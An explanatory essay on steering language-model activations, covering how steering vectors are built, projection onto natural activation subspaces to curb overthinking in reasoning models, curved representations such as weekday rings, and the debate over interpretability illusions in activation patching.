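*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) traces the method to Turner and colleagues, who in 2023 used the difference between opposing prompts. Rimsky and colleagues later averaged many such differences to get a more stable direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a typical set-up. The researchers computed the vector from half of 100 test items, scaled it to length one, multiplied it by α, and added it at every token in layer 40, about halfway through the network. The model always output the most probable next token, so any change in its output came from α. A run with α = 0 served as the control.

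*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often needs to be about as long as the activation, or longer.

The direction found for a behaviour also depends on the examples used to find it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the intervention the same and varied only the activations used to build the vector. This substantially changed how well steering worked across three models and four families of tasks. The best vectors came from moments when the model was about to produce the behaviour, rather than from any text in which the behaviour appeared.

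### Why the monkey result doesn't carry over

The 2014 experimenters changed the decoder, and the monkey had to find neural activity that worked with the new one. He struggled to produce patterns outside the manifold, but they would still have moved the cursor, because a linear decoder applies the same weights to every pattern.

The monkey experiments measured how difficult it was to produce particular patterns of neural activity. Steering a language model removes that difficulty because software can put the model's activations into any state immediately. It is less certain how the later layers will respond. They are nonlinear, and training shaped them on activations that the earlier layers naturally produce, so they may handle an unfamiliar state badly. The weights also stay fixed, and the model has no series of attempts in which to adapt to the steering.

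Direct brain stimulation is a closer parallel to steering than brain-computer interface learning is, because in both stimulation and steering the experimenter sets the activity and observes the consequences. When stimulating monkeys' motor cortex with light pushed its activity well beyond the usual range, the animals still reached normally, so stimulation results don't support a simple rule favouring natural states.

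### On and off as a matter of degree

Suppose a model's activations vary along three perpendicular directions, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 0.1. A steering vector of length 3 moves the state by 1 standard deviation if it points along the first direction, 3 along the second, and 30 along the third. Steering along the first direction probably leads to a state like many the model has produced before, while steering along the third almost certainly doesn't, though there is no sharp boundary between typical and atypical states.

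Most real vectors are mixtures, and a small component in a weak direction can dominate. The total distance in standard deviations is

d = √((v₁/3)² + (v₂/1)² + (v₃/0.1)²)

A vector of length 3 with 99 percent of its squared length along the first direction and 1 percent along the third is about (2.98, 0, 0.3). It moves the state by 1 standard deviation along the first direction and 3 along the third, so d is about 3.2. Nearly all of that distance comes from the third component, which would be hard to notice in the vector itself.

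This is the argument for projection, which removes the components of a steering vector that lie in weak directions. In the example, projection would reduce d to about 1 and barely change the vector's length.

### Projecting a vector to curb overthinking

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, tried this on models that reason step by step before answering. Such models often keep checking an answer they have already found. The researchers sampled 20,000 mathematics questions and had each model answer every question five times. They kept one set of questions for which all five answers ran past 16,000 tokens with many hesitations, and another for which all five stayed under 1,000 tokens with none. They then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets and scaled it to length one to get a direction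 r.

Instead of adding a vector, they removed activity along this direction at every layer and token:

h′ = h − α r(rᵀh)

Setting α = 1 removes the component completely, and a larger α reverses it. As α increased, the answers of R1-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, to the MATH500 problems became shorter at first. They then stopped shrinking, and beyond α = 1.5 they grew almost back to their original length. In one case the model answered a question about powers of 4 with a 1 followed by an endless run of zeros.

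The top ten principal components accounted for over 70 percent of the variance in the activations. The group therefore projected r onto the top components, rescaled the projection to length one, and used it in place of r. With this new vector, the answers kept getting shorter as α increased. The table gives results before and after steering on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and AIME 2024, a much harder math competition.

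| Model | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy (%) | AIME tokens | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 2,035 → 593 | 76.7 → 77.2 | 11,352 → 10,134 | 26.7 → 30.0 |
| R1-7B | 1,143 → 440 | 87.5 → 87.6 | 10,784 → 8,457 | 50.0 → 53.3 |
| R1-8B | 1,217 → 542 | 82.7 → 82.8 | 11,278 → 9,457 | 33.3 → 50.0 |
| R1-14B | 742 → 438 | 93.2 → 93.6 | 9,986 → 8,132 | 66.7 → 63.3 |

The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. R1-8B solved five more problems with projection, but two rival methods each added four on the same model, so projection probably isn't the main reason for the gain.

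Steering along the projected direction gave shorter answers than two competing methods, Dynasor and SEAL, in all 16 combinations of model and mathematics test. Dynasor stops a model once its answer seems settled, while SEAL also uses a steering vector. For R1-7B on MATH500, answers averaged 2,239 tokens with the projected direction, 2,723 with Dynasor, 2,651 with SEAL and 3,824 with no intervention.

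This is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that staying on the manifold is the reason. SEAL lacks the projection, but it also differs from the method in its examples, layer and strength, and in which tokens it changes. The direct comparison of r with its projected version covers only one model on one test.

Even there, the same α doesn't give both versions the same strength. Suppose half of r's squared length lies outside the subspace, where natural activity has almost no component. After r is projected and rescaled, the same α removes twice as much natural activity. This could explain why the projected version works at lower α, but not why the original fails at higher α.

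Sampling error offers another explanation for the benefit. Huang and colleagues show that, if the true difference between the two sets lies inside the subspace, the expected squared length of the part outside it is

(variance outside the subspace) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples. The group used about 100 from each set, so this part amounts to 2 percent of the outside variance. With 1,000 from each, it would be 0.2 percent. If sampling error is the problem, collecting more examples should help as much as projecting.

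Steering R1-7B along the projected direction at α = 0.5 cut its token use on MATH500 by 77 percent but also lowered its accuracy. The group chose α = 0.3 for this model partly from that test, so its MATH500 result is somewhat inflated. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) warns more generally that a fixed push away from overthinking can make a model think too little, because the push has no target.

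### Curved regions

Projecting onto a flat subspace can't help when the natural states lie along a curve within it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven possible answers form a ring, in the order of the week. The output probabilities also form a ring, because the model assigns most of the remaining probability to the days next to the correct one.

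If the ring is a circle of radius 1, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, where no natural state lies, so it leaves the repertoire. But the whole line is in the plane of the circle, so by the 2014 definition it stays within the manifold, and projecting it onto that plane would change nothing.

The researchers fitted a smooth curve through the average activations. They replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points between two answers, either along the curve or along a straight line. Probability moved steadily from one day to the next along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. In some of the four tasks, unrelated words became more probable near the middle of the line than any sensible answer. The researchers also searched for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order, and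 the activations they found followed the curve.

For questions about people's ages, distance along the activation curve correlated almost perfectly with distance between the model's outputs (r = 0.999), while straight-line distance correlated much more weakly (r = 0.36). The gap was smaller for weekdays (0.99 versus 0.89).

Both paths end at the same point, though, so an engineer who wants to change Monday completely into Thursday can use either. The curve matters only for partial changes or for pushes that overshoot. The tasks also have a small set of ordered answers, so the researchers knew what the curve should look like, but nobody knows what it should look like for honesty or politeness.

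*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast. The researchers steered a model's predictions between distributions with different averages and the same spread. Straight-line steering produced predictions unlike any of the target distributions, while steering along a fitted curve kept the predictions much closer to the targets.

Other methods don't need a curve. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes steering between languages, where the activations for each language occupy a separate region. The method chooses α separately for each input so that the steered state lands inside the target region. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, the researchers used a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy data into realistic data. They trained it on natural activations and used it to edit activations after steering.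 In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, this gave more fluent text for the same strength of the intended concept.

That improvement supports the idea that unnatural activations cause some of the damage, but only for fluency. The wider claim that they harm a model's abilities in general is partly an assumption. *Why Steering Works* (2026), for instance, assumes in its mathematical account that a model's abilities decline as a push takes its activations off the manifold.

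### When leaving the natural range does harm

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. They tested three in language models with seven or eight billion parameters: adding a difference between average activations, rebuilding activations from a dictionary of features, and swapping a learned subspace between two inputs. In each case, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural activations differed from each other. Such methods can still change behaviour as intended.

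Some departures are harmless because they lie in directions that the next layer's weights map to zero. Even a push of 30 standard deviations in such a direction leaves that layer's output unchanged, just as output-null activity didn't move the monkeys' cursor.

Other interventions change how the network reaches its answer. Grant and colleagues built a small example with two classes, A and B, and two natural states for each. Three units respond to the state, and each outputs zero unless its input is positive. A total above zero means class A. The steering vector is the average state for A minus the average state for B.

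| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state plus the vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state plus the vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector turns both B states into A, so it succeeds completely if judged only by its effect on behaviour. But with the first B state it works only by activating unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state, so the result would mislead someone studying how the network recognises A.

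When Grant and colleagues project that steered state back among the natural A states, it no longer counts as A. They conclude that the effect came from leaving the natural range. But the projected state is the average of the two A states, and this average also gives a total of zero, so the network doesn't classify it as A. A point between natural states, like the middle of the ring of weekdays, can be as unlike those states as a point outside their range.

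Grant and colleagues then extend the example with a third class, C, and an input that represents context. The steered state still gives A when the context value is below 0.75, but gives C when it is above 0.75. Without steering, no context value below 1 gives C. An engineer who tested the steering vector only at context values below 0.75 would miss this change and think the vector was safe.

Grant and colleagues also trained interventions with a penalty for departing from natural activations. In a small artificial network, this cut the average departure from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99 percent. Interventions that stayed closer to natural activations also worked better on classes they had not been trained on, and the size of the departure accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy. This is the most direct evidence here that staying close to natural states makes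 an intervention more reliable, although the network was far simpler than a language model. They caution that a smaller departure reduces the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't remove it.

### High variance is not the same as causal use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how a combination of two kinds of direction can mislead researchers. A model's activations can vary a great deal along the first kind without affecting its output, while the second kind can affect the output even though activations don't normally vary along it.

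They studied patching, in which researchers run a model on two inputs and copy part of the activation from one run into the other. To patch along a direction v of length one, they replace only the component along v:

h′ = h + (vᵀh_source − vᵀh)v

If this makes the model behave as though it had received the other input, v seems to carry the information that distinguishes them.

Their toy network maps an input x to three hidden units with activity (x, 0, x), then calculates the output with weights (0, 2, 1). The output is x, and all of it comes from unit 3. Unit 1 varies as much as unit 3 but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 is always zero, though changing it would strongly affect the output.

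We can now patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the two irrelevant units. If the input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden activity changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had copied the source input. The variation in unit 1 has switched on unit 2, while unit 3, which normally determines the output, hasn't changed.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. In the task, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives something to somebody, and the model has to supply the name Mary. They patched in activations from sentences with the names in the opposite order to try to make the model choose John. They searched for a direction in one feed-forward layer, where at least three quarters of the dimensions can't affect the layer's output, and for another in the residual stream, the running total that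 carries information from layer to layer.

| What they patched | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
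| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A loss above 100 percent means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. Removing the part of the feed-forward direction that can't influence the output eliminated most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole layer had no useful effect. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction passed the same tests.

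Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions reflect how networks spread information across units, and that natural activity will usually vary partly in directions the next layer ignores.

They also argue that the test is faulty because it rejects unit 3 in the toy network, the one direction everyone accepts. They remove the part of (0, 0, 1) that doesn't affect the output and patch along what remains, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With the same inputs, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so 80 percent of the effect is gone.

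That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than one. Rescaling it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do, gives an output of 5 and keeps the effect intact, whereas Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger. But the misleading direction then passes the test too, because the toy network has a single output and both directions leave the same remainder. The test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network with or without rescaling, which supports the reply's conclusion but not its calculation.

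Their objections to the experiments are only partly convincing. They regard 4.2 percent of answers changed as a failure to find anything, since comparable methods have reached about 85 percent elsewhere. They add that the preference measure can show a large effect when little has changed. If a model gives one name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the measure shows a loss of about half. But in the actual task, the model typically gave the right name odds of about 33 to 1. Losing 46.7 percent of that preference, measured on a logarithmic scale, would leave odds of about 6.5 to 1, which is a substantial change for one layer even if the answer stays the same.

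The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed a model's recall of facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so a direction could change the recalled fact without representing anything general.

Grant and colleagues later pointed out that if a model's activity never normally varies along a direction, any change along it leaves the natural range by definition. They argue that the harm depends on what the researcher claims. Using a normally silent pathway undermines an explanation of how the model usually works, but it matters less to an engineer who only wants different behaviour, unless the pathway responds differently in another context. Researchers usually add steering vectors to the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think this problem is less likely.

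### What to check before using a steering vector

An engineer can measure the natural range of any direction, weak or strong, by running the model on ordinary text of the relevant kind, then express the planned push in standard deviations. Comparing the steered state with its nearest natural neighbours can reveal curvature in the natural activity that standard deviations miss. The BCI work supports making such an estimate in advance, because researchers used one to predict which decoders monkeys would learn. It also gives some reason to prefer natural directions when a model has to produce the activity itself, through prompting or training. The separate claim that a steering vector is safer inside the natural range is supported by experiments on models.

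Steering along a direction may not change behaviour even if the model's activity naturally varies widely along it, so this effect needs its own test. Useful controls include α = 0, random vectors that move the state by the same number of standard deviations, and prompts not used to compute the vector. Experiments that stimulated monkey cortex support testing behaviour separately, because how far a current moved neural activity overall didn't predict its effect on the hand.

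The monkey experiments don't show how much steering a language model harms its other abilities. Huang and colleagues tested their mathematics-derived direction on programming and science questions, where it shortened answers by 12 to 27 percent without reducing accuracy. Two vectors can be compared fairly by setting each to the strength that produces the same change in the target behaviour, then testing both on unrelated tasks. If the less natural vector did less damage, it would be the better choice.
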